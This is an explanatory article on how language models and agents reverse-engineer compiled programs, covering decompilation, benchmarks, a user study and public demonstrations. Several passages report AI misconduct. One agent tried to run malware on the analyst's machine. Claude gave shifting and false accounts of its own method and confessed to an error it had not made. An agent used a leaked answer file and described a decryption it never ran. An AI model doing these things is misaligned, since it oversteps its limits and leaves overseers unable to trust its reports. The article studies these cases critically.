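# Can language models reverse-engineer code they have never seen, and what do demonstrations of it show?

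## What is code reverse engineering, and when is a task new to a model?

Code reverse engineering is finding out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Security analysts do it to malware because its writers keep the source code private. Others do it to keep old software running after its vendor has gone, or to make a new program read an old program's files. *SoK: Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to the military and industrial language of the mid-1900s, when it meant the systematic study of captured equipment. The standard definition for software, which dates from 1990, is analysing a system to identify its parts and their relations, and to represent it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. The IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering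 & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reproduces this definition.

For most of that time the analysts were people with specialised tools. Since 2025 many of them have handed the work to language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous body of text and program code. With further training it can answer questions and write programs, but by itself it only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a debugger. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the output, and the model then chooses the next step. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as continuing until the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget.

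### What a compiler throws away

Programmers write source code as text in a language such as C, with named variables and functions and comments for other programmers. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into machine code, a string of numbers in which each group encodes one small operation, such as adding two values, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another instruction depending on the last comparison. The resulting file is called a binary.

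The compiler drops most of what made the source readable because the processor doesn't need it. Comments are lost first, since the parsing stage does not pass them on, according to *DIRE* (2019), a paper on recovering variable names. The compiler also drops variable names. Function names can survive in a table inside the file, but developers often delete the table before they ship, which leaves a stripped binary. Types are mostly lost, so a price and a count of lives in a game both end up as plain 32-bit numbers. The code also loses its structure. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) describes how loops and conditions turn into jumps, and a record with named fields turns into memory reads at fixed distances from an address. Optimisation then rearranges what is left, for example by copying a short function into every place that calls it.

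Different source texts can also compile to the same machine code. In *Multiplying with a constant*, Matt Godbolt (2025) wrote the multiplication of a number by 522 as a sum of three bit shifts, but the compiler turned the sum back into the single multiply instruction it would have emitted anyway. The binary therefore doesn't show which version he wrote. For this reason, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?*, set the practical goal as readable code that behaves the same, rather than the original source.

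Disassemblers and decompilers work in the opposite direction from a compiler. A disassembler turns machine code into assembly, which is the same instructions written as text, one per line. To do this, it needs the processor's instruction set, the rules that fix which bits stand for the operation and which stand for its inputs. A decompiler goes further and produces something like source code. According to Kohli and colleagues, it rewrites the instructions in a neutral intermediate form, traces where values come from and where jumps lead, infers types, and prints C-like code. Programmers built the first decompilers in the 1960s to move software from one make of computer to another. Shimane and colleagues credit the Hex-Rays decompiler of 2007 with making C-like output the standard, and the open-source release of Ghidra in 2019 with giving researchers a production-quality tool.

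### One function in four forms

For example, a shop might charge ten coins per item, or nine per item on orders of more than ten items. A function that calculates the total for n items would return n*9 when n is above 10 and n*10 otherwise.

```c
/* Ten coins apiece; nine apiece on orders of more than ten. */
int order_price(int quantity)
{
    if (quantity > 10)
        return quantity * 9;
    return quantity * 10;
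}
```

An optimising compiler for x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop PCs, could turn this into the fifteen bytes below, shown with their addresses on the left and the assembly on the right. The notes after the semicolons were added for explanation and would not appear in a disassembler's output.

```
401130:  83 ff 0a    cmp  edi, 10           ; compare n with 10
401133:  7e 04       jle  401139            ; 10 or less: go to 401139
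401135:  8d 04 ff    lea  eax, [rdi+rdi*8]  ; result = n + 8n
401138:  c3          ret
401139:  8d 04 bf    lea  eax, [rdi+rdi*4]  ; result = n + 4n
40113c:  01 c0       add  eax, eax          ; double the result
40113e:  c3          ret
```

The comment, both names and the number nine no longer appear anywhere in the fifteen bytes. The instruction `lea` is meant for calculating memory addresses, and it can add a value to 1, 2, 4 or 8 times another. Compilers also use it for arithmetic because, as Godbolt explains, additions and shifts take the processor less work than a multiplication. The compiler therefore computes nine times n as n plus 8n. Ten times n takes two instructions, one to calculate 5n and one to double it. The Stack Overflow user "overseas" lists that pair in *multiplication with constant imul or shl add combination* as what most optimising compilers produce.

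A decompiler undoes the trick and finds the multiplications again. In the style of Ghidra its output would look roughly like this:

```c
int FUN_00401130(int param_1)
{
    if (param_1 < 0xb) {
        return param_1 * 10;
    }
    return param_1 * 9;
}
```

This is correct and not hard to follow, although the test is now reversed and compares with eleven, written in hexadecimal. The output for larger functions is much worse. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) lists the common problems: types such as `undefined4`, variables such as `uVar1`, bare memory offsets, and frequent `goto` statements. A reverse engineer may have to work through a few thousand such functions that call one another under names like `FUN_00401130`.

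The last form is what an analyst, or a model, might write after some thought:

```c
int bulk_price(int units)
{
    int unit_price = (units > 10) ? 9 : 10;
    return units * unit_price;
}
```

The recovered code differs from the original line by line but computes the same thing. The arithmetic is certain because anyone can work it out from the instructions, but the names can't be recovered that way. The same fifteen bytes could serve equally well in a shop's pricing code or in a game that deducts a tenth of the points after the tenth round. An analyst has to infer the name `bulk_price` from other evidence, perhaps a nearby function that prints "Your total is". Machine learning has been applied largely to this part of the job. Of the 394 studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 117 use it, and they concentrate on recovering names, tidying decompiler output and translating binaries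 to source in one step. Older methods still dominate the recovery of jumps and loops. Kohli and colleagues stress that a model's ability to fill in plausible details can also produce clean code that does something subtly different from the binary.

### Five jobs with one name

"The model reverse-engineered the program" can describe very different achievements. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026), a survey of 246 papers, counts 22 kinds of task, from finding where functions begin to assigning malware to families, and describes the field's problems as interdependent. A coarser division into five goals is enough for judging claims about language models.

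One goal of reverse engineering is to explain what code does. For example, "Orders above ten get a tenth off" fully explains the shop function without any code. Another goal is to recover readable source, as in the last listing above. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that an agent may understand what a program does without recovering its original names, types or source.

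A third goal is to reproduce the behaviour in new code, which may not require reading any of the original instructions. Someone could run the shop function on every number from 1 to 30, notice the pattern and write a replacement in Python. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets agents this kind of task for 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. The agent gets a working program and its documentation and has to build a codebase that behaves the same way. Spence and colleagues object that this measures reimplementation rather than the recovery of meaning from a binary, since the programs are famous, the documentation reveals their purpose, and the rules exclude decompilers. That seems right, though it does not mean the task is easy.

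The fourth goal is to learn how a file format or network protocol works by studying a program that uses it. In one task built by Spence and colleagues, the agent gets the binary of a program that compresses files but can't decompress them. The agent must work out the compression steps and write a decompressor that restores the original files byte for byte. In another task, the agent gets a client program and five partial recordings of network traffic, and must write software that can communicate with the live server.

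Finally, people reverse-engineer programs to find hidden flaws. An analyst who happens to look in the right place can find one while understanding almost none of the program. In the shop function, ten items cost 100 coins but eleven cost 99. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the function is for. A shopkeeper would want to know about it, but the designer of a scoring rule might have intended it.

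### Degrees of novelty

Language models learn from text that people have published, and people publish a great deal about programs. A "new" task can be new in several respects, so it helps to ask what exactly the model could not have read about. The benchmark of Spence and colleagues, SRE-Bench, is the most useful guide here, because its makers spent over 5,000 expert hours writing 19 programs from private specifications so that no model could have met them. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.)

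The mildest degree of novelty is an unpublished program made of familiar parts. One SRE-Bench target is a text-terminal dungeon game with twenty floors, shops, spells and quests, in about 20,000 lines of code. No model has been trained on that code. But hobbyists have published many games of this type, and a model trained on some of them can predict, before it opens the file, that the program will have an inventory, a line-of-sight routine and a random number generator.

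A designer can go further and remove the features experts use to recognise an algorithm. Many standard algorithms contain distinctive constants. The encryption standard AES, for instance, normally comes with a table of 256 values that begins 63, 7C, 77, 7B, and an expert who recognises the table can name the cipher without reading the code around it. The network protocol in SRE-Bench keeps the general structure of a standard encryption scheme but replaces the constants. Another target contains a cipher that looks like a well-known one but works differently, and it places genuine standard checksums in dead-end modules. The compressor derives its constants from a secret value while it runs, so they don't appear in the file. The designers say that the building blocks are standard types of mechanism and that the difficulty comes from how they are combined.

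The third degree concerns protection, meaning changes to a binary that keep its behaviour but hinder analysis. Some protections have public source code, such as UPX, a free tool that compresses binaries and can also unpack them. But Spence and colleagues point out that many techniques common in commercial products have no mature public implementation. SRE-Bench adds 44 purpose-written mechanisms. As far as its makers know, more than half have no public implementation, mostly in families such as code that stays encrypted until it runs. The ideas still draw on commercial products, so the novelty is in the implementation. Published research offers little help with undoing protections, which is not the main task of any of the 246 papers in *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing*.

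In the hardest case, the instruction set itself is undocumented, so the analyst cannot even translate the program into assembly. *Discovery of Endianness and Instruction Size Characteristics in Binary Programs* (2024) calls identifying the instruction set an essential first step, and gives proprietary processors and custom virtual machines as common cases where it is unknown. A virtual machine is a processor that exists only in software, and the program usually includes the interpreter that runs it, so a patient analyst can learn the rules by reading the interpreter's ordinary machine code. A physical chip's rules are built into its hardware, but researchers who have the chip can still run instructions and watch what changes. *InstrSem*, which automates this, recovered the correct meaning of over 97% of the base instructions of RV64I. That instruction set is documented, so the system's makers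 could check the answers.

SRE-Bench also has firmware (the built-in software of a device) for a microcontroller that does not exist outside the benchmark. This probably falls short of the hardest degree, because the programmers wrote the firmware in C, C++ and Rust, so the core instruction set is presumably one that ordinary compilers support, and the invented parts are the memory layout, the attached devices and several small virtual machines.

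These degrees of novelty don't rank tasks by difficulty. A huge unpublished program made of ordinary parts may take far more work to reverse-engineer than a tiny one with an unusual cipher. Code at every degree is also partly familiar, if only because the same kinds of people, using the same textbooks, designed all of it.

### Obscure is not unseen

Rarity is a poor guide to what a model has read, as a Chinese processor called pi32v2 shows. Aznarez and Borgogno's *No Spec, No Problem*, an account from the security company Faraday, describes how they extracted the firmware from an internet-connected vape and opened it in Ghidra, which showed only raw numbers. They write that the chip had no public specification, no Ghidra support and "no real tooling". Their pipeline combined a language model with ordinary code and worked from the output of the manufacturer's own disassembler. In about two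 and a half hours, for roughly $25 of computing, it produced a Ghidra plug-in that made the firmware readable.

Damien Cauquil of the company Quarkslab worked on the same processor family by hand, starting from a twelve-euro smartwatch, and needed about four weeks for the instructions. His paper, *Rétro-ingénierie d'un micrologiciel pour architecture Pi32v2* (2026), gives a fuller account of what was already public. It cites a GitHub repository where Andrey Grigoryev had described the architecture and part of the instruction set, and a Ghidra module that Grigoryev began in 2022. The manufacturer's development kit was also on GitHub, and the processor descends from Analog Devices' Blackfin design. The old module failed on so many instructions that it was close to useless for the watch, so both teams still had substantial work to do. But the claim of "no Ghidra support" is wrong, and the Faraday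 account doesn't rule out that the model had seen pi32v2 before, as a model trained on public code could well have.

The same doubt is stronger for old programs. Enthusiasts have had plenty of time to post disassemblies, file format descriptions and cheat codes for a program that is thirty years old. Security puzzles have the same problem. Benkraouda and colleagues warn that solutions to many public reverse-engineering challenges are online, so a correct answer may come from memory, and researchers have had to devise tests to distinguish recall from reasoning. A payroll tool that a company wrote last month for its own use is much more likely to be new to a model than a forgotten game from 1991.

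A model can also have a head start on unseen code if it knows roughly what the code is for. Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993), in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, argued that people understand a program by relating its structures to what they already know about the world. An analyst who is told that the fifteen bytes in the earlier example come from a web shop will see a bulk discount and look for the code that adds tax and postage. Without the hint, the analyst sees only a threshold and two multiplications. This is why Spence and colleagues argue for strict secrecy. They say that only an exact leak does damage in many other security tests, whereas in reverse engineering even a vague idea of a program's purpose guides the reading from the top down. An early build of one of their programs still contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable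 text, and an agent found the trigger by searching for text, with almost no analysis.

An analyst with a job to finish should use every such clue. In the 1990 taxonomy, design recovery is reverse engineering that adds domain knowledge and outside information to what can be learned from the system itself. Clues matter when someone offers a success as evidence about unseen code, because the model may have got part of its answer from the file name, the wording of the task or the manual. SRE-Bench includes such clues too. In the dungeon game task, the agent gets the player's manual along with the binary.

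## How does a language model take a program apart?

People use language models on binaries in two ways. The model can work as a translator, which takes one function, as assembly or decompiler output, and writes source code for it in a single step. It can also work as an agent, which chooses what to look at, calls the tools a human analyst would use, and can test its own guesses. Translation came first, and most published methods for recovering source code still work that way. But it handles only one function at a time, so it isn't enough to take apart a whole program.

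### Translation in one step

Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?*, tried the simplest approach. They pasted C code and a question about it into a prompt for Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and recorded its answer. Hu and colleagues date the use of language models in reverse engineering from this study. One of the test programs waits for a network message and deletes the files in the directory given in the message. From the original source, Codex correctly worked out that the message is the letter d followed by a path, and it still did so after the researchers replaced the program's own names with random letters. When they compiled the program and gave Codex Ghidra's decompiled version, it answered that the client sends "a string of length 0x400", which is only the size of the buffer that receives the message. In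 the full test, Codex answered 72,754 of 136,260 true-or-false questions correctly, or 53%, which is hardly better than chance.

One remedy was to train a model for decompilation. A translation model learns from pairs of texts that mean the same thing in two languages, and a compiler makes it possible to produce such pairs with little effort. Anyone can compile a C function, disassemble the result, and pair the assembly with the original. Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM4Decompile* with ExeBench, a public collection of five million C functions. They compiled the functions at four levels of optimisation, so the model saw several machine-code versions of the same source. After cleaning, they had 7.2 million pairs, plus 1.6 million from code complete enough to run.

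Each training example consists of the assembly, the question "What is the source code?", and the source. The model predicts the source one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the source code, each of which the model predicts from the assembly and the source tokens before it. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the sum, and a token given a probability of 1 adds nothing.

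In the shop function from the previous section, the formula counts the name `order_price` towards the loss even though nothing in the fifteen bytes determines it, so training teaches the model to guess plausible names. If the model writes `>=` instead of `>`, it gets only one token wrong out of a few dozen, but the recovered function charges the wrong price for ten items.

Tan and colleagues therefore judged the finished model by compiling its output and running tests on it. Their 6.7-billion-parameter version passed on 45% of a set of small self-contained problems and 18% of functions from real projects, compared with 16% and 4% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o. On the small problems, their model scored 68% for unoptimised code but under 40% at every other optimisation level. A second version, which took Ghidra's output as input instead of assembly, did about 16% better than the first.

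Since then, researchers have increasingly let the model revise its answer. A script compiles the answer, runs any available tests, and sends the errors back to the model. Of the 18 methods Kohli and colleagues reviewed, only one used such a loop before 2026, and four more did in 2026. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) still describes the single pass as the dominant approach.

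Kohli and colleagues also ran eight of the methods on 500 functions, each compiled in 90 ways for nine kinds of processor. The best method, a scripted repair loop called Agent4Decompile, produced working code for 58% of the samples. LLM4Decompile, which translates the code once, reached 26% with Ghidra's output and 5% with assembly. The repair loop may not explain the whole gap, because Agent4Decompile used a recent general-purpose model, while LLM4Decompile used its own older model, trained only on x86 code. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of repair better by using the same model throughout. One round of compiler errors raised the share of working C functions from 47% to 59%, although the code became harder to read as the model added material to satisfy the compiler.

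Agent4Decompile follows a fixed script, so it is not an agent despite its name. Kohli and colleagues found only one true agent among the 18 methods, and they could not test it because its author had not published the code. Their ranking therefore does not measure how well agents perform.

### The agent's loop

*Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (Apvrille and Nakov, 2025) describes a plug-in that connects a language model to radare2, a free disassembler operated by typed commands. The plug-in sends the model text about the binary, never the binary itself. The first message contains general instructions, basic facts about the binary with a list of its functions, the user's question, and a description of four tools. The model can use these tools to request a radare2 command, run the binary, or run its own Python or JavaScript program. The plug-in carries out each request and returns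 the result, until the model replies without asking for a tool or the exchange reaches a preset limit.

Suppose the shop function is in a stripped program with two thousand others, and someone asks an agent how the program calculates prices. The agent can sensibly start by listing the readable text in the file and finding the entry point, the address where the program starts. Text survives compilation because the program has to print it. If the list includes "Your total is", the agent can use Ghidra to find the function that uses that text to print the total, then decompile that function.

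The printing function gets its number from `FUN_00401130`, so the agent decompiles that next and sees a threshold and two multiplications. It then looks at that function's other callers. One passes in a number the customer typed after the prompt "How many?", which suggests that the parameter is a quantity. The agent proposes that the function applies a bulk discount and renames it `bulk_price`.

So far the agent has only read the code, and it may have misread it. Ghidra's version compares the quantity with `0xb`, which is eleven. An agent that took this for ten would conclude that the discount starts at ten items. A short script can catch the mistake, where `run_program` stands for code that starts the shop program, enters a quantity and reads the total:

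```python
def predicted(n):
    return n * 9 if n >= 10 else n * 10

for n in range(1, 31):
    actual = run_program(n)
    if actual != predicted(n):
        print(n, actual, predicted(n))
```

The script would print one line, `10 100 90`, meaning that the program charges 100 coins for ten items but the agent expected 90. The agent would then change `>=` to `>`, run the script again and get no mismatches. If it had tried only 5, 20 and 100 items, it would have missed the error.

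Apvrille and Nakov saw the same cycle with malware that encrypts its text. The model reads the decryption routine, writes a Python version, runs it, and uses the error messages to fix it until it produces readable text. They also saw why someone should supervise the model. While analysing one piece of Linux malware, it tried to start a debugging session that would have run the malware on the analyst's computer. The plug-in requires the user to approve every command, and the user refused this one.

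Real runs are less orderly than the shop example. Benkraouda and colleagues recorded nine models working on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and compared the successful runs with the failed ones. For all nine models, the successful runs on the harder puzzles tended to move from reading code to writing scripts, while the failed ones repeated commands and reread the same code. Writing scripts may be a result of understanding the code rather than a way to reach that understanding, because an agent that hasn't understood the code has nothing to put in a script.

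Some users try to make agents test their hypotheses systematically. In *LLM assisted reverse engineering*, ioma8 (2026) describes telling agents that get stuck to write one hypothesis in a table, design an experiment to settle it, record the result, and repeat. When reading the code isn't enough, ioma8 lets the agent stop the program at chosen points with a debugger or insert code that logs what the program is doing. ioma8 considers the hypothesis table crucial but doesn't compare these runs with runs that lacked it.

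Many analysts connect a model to a tool such as Ghidra through a ready-made bridge, a small program that exposes the tool's functions in a form the model can call. Bridges often follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to language models. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) covers an open-source project that links coding agents to the disassemblers Ghidra, IDA and Hopper. The agents include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the 2022 model. The project has over 200,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, which indicates wide interest but doesn't measure how well the project works. The research systems reviewed in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) also mostly rely on Ghidra or IDA.

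### Programs too big to read

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. In 2022 Codex had room for 4,098 tokens. Later models accept far more, but a disassembled program can be too long even for them. At roughly four bytes per instruction, a megabyte of machine code holds about 250,000 instructions. If each printed line takes ten to twenty tokens, the listing comes to between 2.5 and 5 million tokens, which is too long for a model with room for a million. Many applications are much larger than a megabyte.

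Long conversations also cost money, because the harness sends the earlier text again with each request. Apvrille and Nakov note that even the opening list of functions can be very long, and they advise sending only the relevant part. A harness can cut the conversation off at a fixed length, but this may remove something the agent needs. It can also replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Some such measure is hard to avoid in long runs. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the results page for the benchmark of Spence and colleagues, shows runs of about 40 to more than 470 steps, the most expensive of which cost $137.

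Agents therefore need to keep their findings outside the context. Reverse-engineering tools already have a place for them, since human analysts can't remember two thousand functions either. Ghidra and IDA store the names, types and comments an analyst adds in a database for each project. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) describes an agent that wrote to this database through an MCP bridge as it renamed functions and worked out types.

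This works well as a memory because the tool shows each note where it is relevant. Once the agent has renamed `FUN_00401130`, Ghidra prints `bulk_price` in every function that calls it. The agent may open the checkout routine hundreds of steps later, when the original listing has dropped out of its context, and the name saves it from reading the function again. But Ghidra shows a wrong name just as reliably. If the agent had decided that the function scored rounds in a game and called it `round_points`, the checkout routine would look like part of a game too.

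Names can't record everything, so ioma8 also tells the agent to write its findings to text files. These files help the agent resume work after compaction and let another agent or a person take over.

### People working with a model

Often a person chooses what to examine and checks the results, while the model answers questions. Basque, Doria and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 68% called the models occasionally beneficial, 25% highly advantageous and 7% unhelpful. The most common use was summarizing a function. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts, so the survey can't show how common these habits are among analysts in general.

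The main experiment had 48 participants, half of whom described themselves as novices and half as experts. Each worked on two programs of a little over 400 lines, a server with its own network protocol and an encrypted file manager. For one program, chosen at random, they could use a plug-in for IDA that summarised functions, suggested names, looked for vulnerabilities and answered open-ended questions. For the other, they had IDA alone. Nobody could run the programs or use a debugger. The participants wrote down how to access a hidden file, and two researchers graded each write-up from 0 to 8. The main measure was the grade divided by the minutes spent.

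With a model, novices averaged 0.07 points per minute, compared with 0.04 without, a gain of 98% before rounding. Their rate no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate, which barely changed with a model. The novices' gain should be treated with caution, because the paper elsewhere gives their unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the gain less than a fifth. The measure also favours people who stop early, since someone who earns four points in forty minutes and gives up does as well as someone who earns all eight in eighty.

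The experts' average was flat, but they spent their time differently with a model. They finished four functions that implement standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but took at least three times as long on two custom ones. The models' names for functions show a similar divide. On 13 functions with standard algorithms, the models chose a correct name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the participants. On the other 37, the models scored 57% and the participants 65%, a difference that may be due to chance.

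Three participants followed a wrong suggestion from the model and reported a memory error in the server that did not exist. They spent far longer than average on the functions concerned. People who used the vulnerability feature more also tended to understand less, though they may have turned to it because they were struggling. The paper reports mistakes in 20 of the 96 write-ups, ten of which came from people working without a model. These figures don't support the claim that EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, makes in its summary, that the model's suggestions misled people in about 20% of sessions.

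Participants who renamed more things by hand understood the programs better, but having the model fill in names was not linked to better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to an idea about the code, and that an automatic name lets the analyst skip this step. This is plausible, but people who already understand a program will also find it easier to name its parts.

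The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The plug-in's ready-made features also sent the model one function at a time, so the person had to pick the function, judge the answer and decide where to look next. An agent makes those decisions itself. The lack of benefit for experts is therefore weak evidence about what an expert could do with a current agent.

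### Who did the work?

When an agent succeeds, the model, the tools and the person using them have all contributed. Changing one and holding the others fixed helps separate their contributions. Vals AI varied the model and gave every agent in its benchmark the same tools, including Ghidra, radare2 and a debugger, through a single command line. Nearly all runs included disassembly and decompilation, even those by models that scored badly. Vals AI concludes that access to tools does not explain the large gaps between models' scores.

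Benkraouda and colleagues also kept the harness fixed, and varied the instructions as well as the model. On the harder of their two puzzle sets, the best of four prompting styles raised a model's success rate by about seven to twelve percentage points over the default. The success rates of the four models in that comparison spanned 21 points under the default instructions, so the choice of model mattered more, though the prompt also had a sizeable effect. The researchers ran each combination only once per puzzle, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

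Tools that every model shares can't explain why some models do better than others, but all the models might fail without them. Measuring a tool's contribution requires comparing results with and without it, which Kohli and colleagues did on a small scale, with 50 public C functions. The same model recovered working code about 64% more often from the output of Ghidra, a decompiler that uses no language model, than from assembly. At least in this test, that was a bigger gain than the 37% from replacing a 12-billion-parameter model with a 31-billion-parameter one in a single pass.

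The person's share of the work is the hardest to measure. In April 2025 Apvrille and Nakov wrote that an experienced analyst must constantly guide the model. By November 2026 ioma8 could give an agent a binary and usually leave it to work. These are practitioners' impressions of different models on different targets, but they fit what one would expect from better models.

ioma8 still gives the agent a good deal of help. The agent works with written instructions for each tool, and ioma8 finds that agents often give up too early without them. When an agent gets stuck, ioma8 reads its log and suggests another approach, such as searching the program's text instead of following calls from function to function. A hint like that can decide whether the run succeeds, but it doesn't show in the recovered code. If the published account also omits it, readers will credit the model for it.

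## What have public demonstrations achieved?

Anyone can try a language model on an old program, and since 2025 many people have done so and published the results. These demonstrations have no fixed list of tasks, and the people who publish them don't have to count failed attempts. By October 2026 technology magazines were covering them as a trend. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) listed GoldenEye, Halo, Photoshop and bank mainframes among the targets, and *People Are Using 'AI Decompiling' to Hack Their Things* (Koebler, 2026) covered the subject in the same month. The demonstrations vary a lot in what the model had to start from, and the first one to attract wide attention led to an argument about what its model had been given.

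### Claude 3.7 and the old DOS programs

In early 2025 a Reddit user called cwil192 uploaded RACHEL.EXE, a small Visual Basic program written 27 years earlier, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Claude quickly wrote a Python version, which worked once it had sound files with suitable names. The story spread, and some readers took it as a step towards general intelligence. Others called it a parlour trick. They pointed out that Visual Basic programs contain p-code, which is compact code for an interpreter instead of machine code, along with a lot of text left over from the source. They thought Claude had extracted the text and guessed the rest.

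cwil192 apparently never posted the file, so nobody else could settle the matter. Andrew Schulman of Software Litigation Consulting, who examines software for lawsuits, tried the same thing on programs of his own.

Schulman's first target was MAKEDBF.EXE, a 38-kilobyte DOS program that he wrote in C in 1988. It turns plain text into files for dBase III, a database product of the time. Claude produced about 1,000 lines of C in less than an hour. Schulman pasted in the compiler's error messages, Claude corrected the code, and the program then worked on several examples. In one, it turned a directory listing into a database that a separate viewer could open. Schulman no longer had the original source code, so he could not compare Claude's code with it.

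Claude had probably never received the machine code, though. Its interface labelled the upload as text with 434 lines, and when Schulman ran a standard utility that extracts the readable text from a file, he got a similar number, 459. That text included error messages that showed the program's limits, such as one about having more than 128 fields, and a help screen explaining the command-line options. The dBase file format is a published standard. Someone who knows a program's purpose, options, limits and output format can write a replacement without seeing its machine code. Claude called its method "constraint-based reconstruction", meaning that it wrote a program to fit all the evidence it had.

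Schulman replied to the sceptics that this is reverse engineering too. He argued that insisting on going from binary to assembly to C is an "overly-narrow view" of the job, and that correctly guessing what a program does from scraps of text is a kind of inference. He has a point, since the 1990 taxonomy already includes the use of outside knowledge in recovering a design. He also got a working tool out of it. But the result is almost worthless as evidence that Claude 3.7 could read machine code, which is what many people took it to show.

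The method also leaves gaps that the model has to fill. Suppose the shop program from the earlier example had a help screen with the words "a discount on bulk orders". That text fits a discount above ten items or above twenty. The right number is in the machine code, so a model that can't see the machine code has to guess it.

Something similar happened with Schulman's second program, regress3.exe, an 86-kilobyte Windows program from about 2015. It fits four kinds of curve (linear, logarithmic, exponential and power) to a set of points and reports the best one. It chooses by comparing r², a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely a curve follows the points. Claude's first version fitted all four curves and printed all the results. It got most of the parts right but missed the program's purpose. Schulman told Claude to look at what the program did with r², and the next version chose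 the best curve. But when asked directly, Claude said it had never disassembled the file.

So Schulman disassembled it himself. The listing far exceeded Claude's message limit, so he cut it to 78 kilobytes by removing most of the library and startup code. Claude used this shortened listing to write C code that compiled and behaved like the original on his test data. He had the source code for this program, unlike MAKEDBF, so he could see what the tests had missed.

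The worst error was a rule, absent from the original, that a curve counts as a fit only if its r² is at least 0.7. Claude had seen the assembly load some constant for a comparison, and later explained that 0.7 is a common threshold in statistics. If the best curve for a set of points has an r² of only 0.5, the original would report that curve, but Claude's version would print "Regressions didn't work". Schulman's test file contained square roots with some random noise, and a power curve evidently fitted them well enough to pass the threshold.

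Claude also listed its own mistakes after it received the source, and rated its work "75-80% accurate". Schulman doubted the figure, which had no calculation behind it. The list isn't reliable either. It includes the formula for r², which Claude said it had got wrong by using the square of the correlation coefficient. The original calculates this, where n is the number of points and b is the variable `b1`:

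```
r² = b · (nΣxy − ΣxΣy) / (nΣy² − (Σy)²)
```

If `b1` is the slope of the fitted line, as its name and position suggest, then by the standard formula

```
b  = (nΣxy − ΣxΣy) / (nΣx² − (Σx)²)
```

and putting the second line into the first gives

```
r² = (nΣxy − ΣxΣy)² / [(nΣx² − (Σx)²) · (nΣy² − (Σy)²)]
```

which is the square of the correlation coefficient. Apart from rounding, the two versions agree. Claude had confessed to an error it hadn't made, and Schulman accepted the confession.

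Its descriptions of its own method were no better. In the MAKEDBF chat, it first mentioned patterns in the binary and later said it had worked entirely from readable text. In the regress3 chat, Schulman suggested that it was underselling itself and showed it the other conversation. It then claimed to have used the more sophisticated method described there, but retracted the claim when he asked whether it was true. Quarkslab's *defeating ai assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes a more blatant case from tests of agents on purpose-built puzzles. One agent found a file with the answers in its workspace, returned the correct strings, and wrote a fluent description of an AES decryption it had never run. Anyone who wants to know how an agent got its answer needs the log of its commands.

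Schulman's third main test, on a 1995 mortgage application form called LOANAPP.EXE, shows how much a person's hints can help. Claude described the form well but missed the program's main feature, pen input. A general question about how users entered data didn't help. Claude searched for words like "stylus" and "ink" only after Schulman said he believed the app was pen-based. It then found six pieces of evidence, including a component name, PENCNTRL.VBX, that had been in the text from the start.

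Schulman checked the regress3 transcript by printing it out and going through it line by line, which took him several times as long as the original session.

### Games rebuilt from their code

Later projects gave the model much better access to the code. A developer who goes by banteg used AI agents to rewrite Crimsonland, a 2003 shooter distributed as a stripped Windows binary, as a playable game in 46,800 lines of Python. The agents worked with Ghidra, which showed the code, and with WinDbg and Frida, which showed what the original game did as it ran. Fans had tried to make open-source versions before, so the game's rules were already fairly well known, but banteg aimed to match the original more strictly, including its timing, arithmetic, random numbers and even the quirks of its menus.

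Random numbers make this test sensitive to small mistakes. A game uses them to decide things like where the next monster appears, but they come from a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting value. If both versions start from the same value and receive the same key presses, they should stay in step. If a monster in the rewrite dies slightly too early and the code draws one random number too few, every later monster may appear in the wrong place. An automatic comparison will then catch a mistake that a player might never have noticed. For the same reason, the rewrite has to round numbers exactly as the original does. The original uses 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, whereas Python normally keeps about sixteen.

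This comparison is far stronger evidence than the handful of runs that MAKEDBF got, at least for the situations it covers. It's weaker as evidence about the model, because setting up such a comparison takes skill and no one can tell from a finished game which parts came from banteg and which from the agents.

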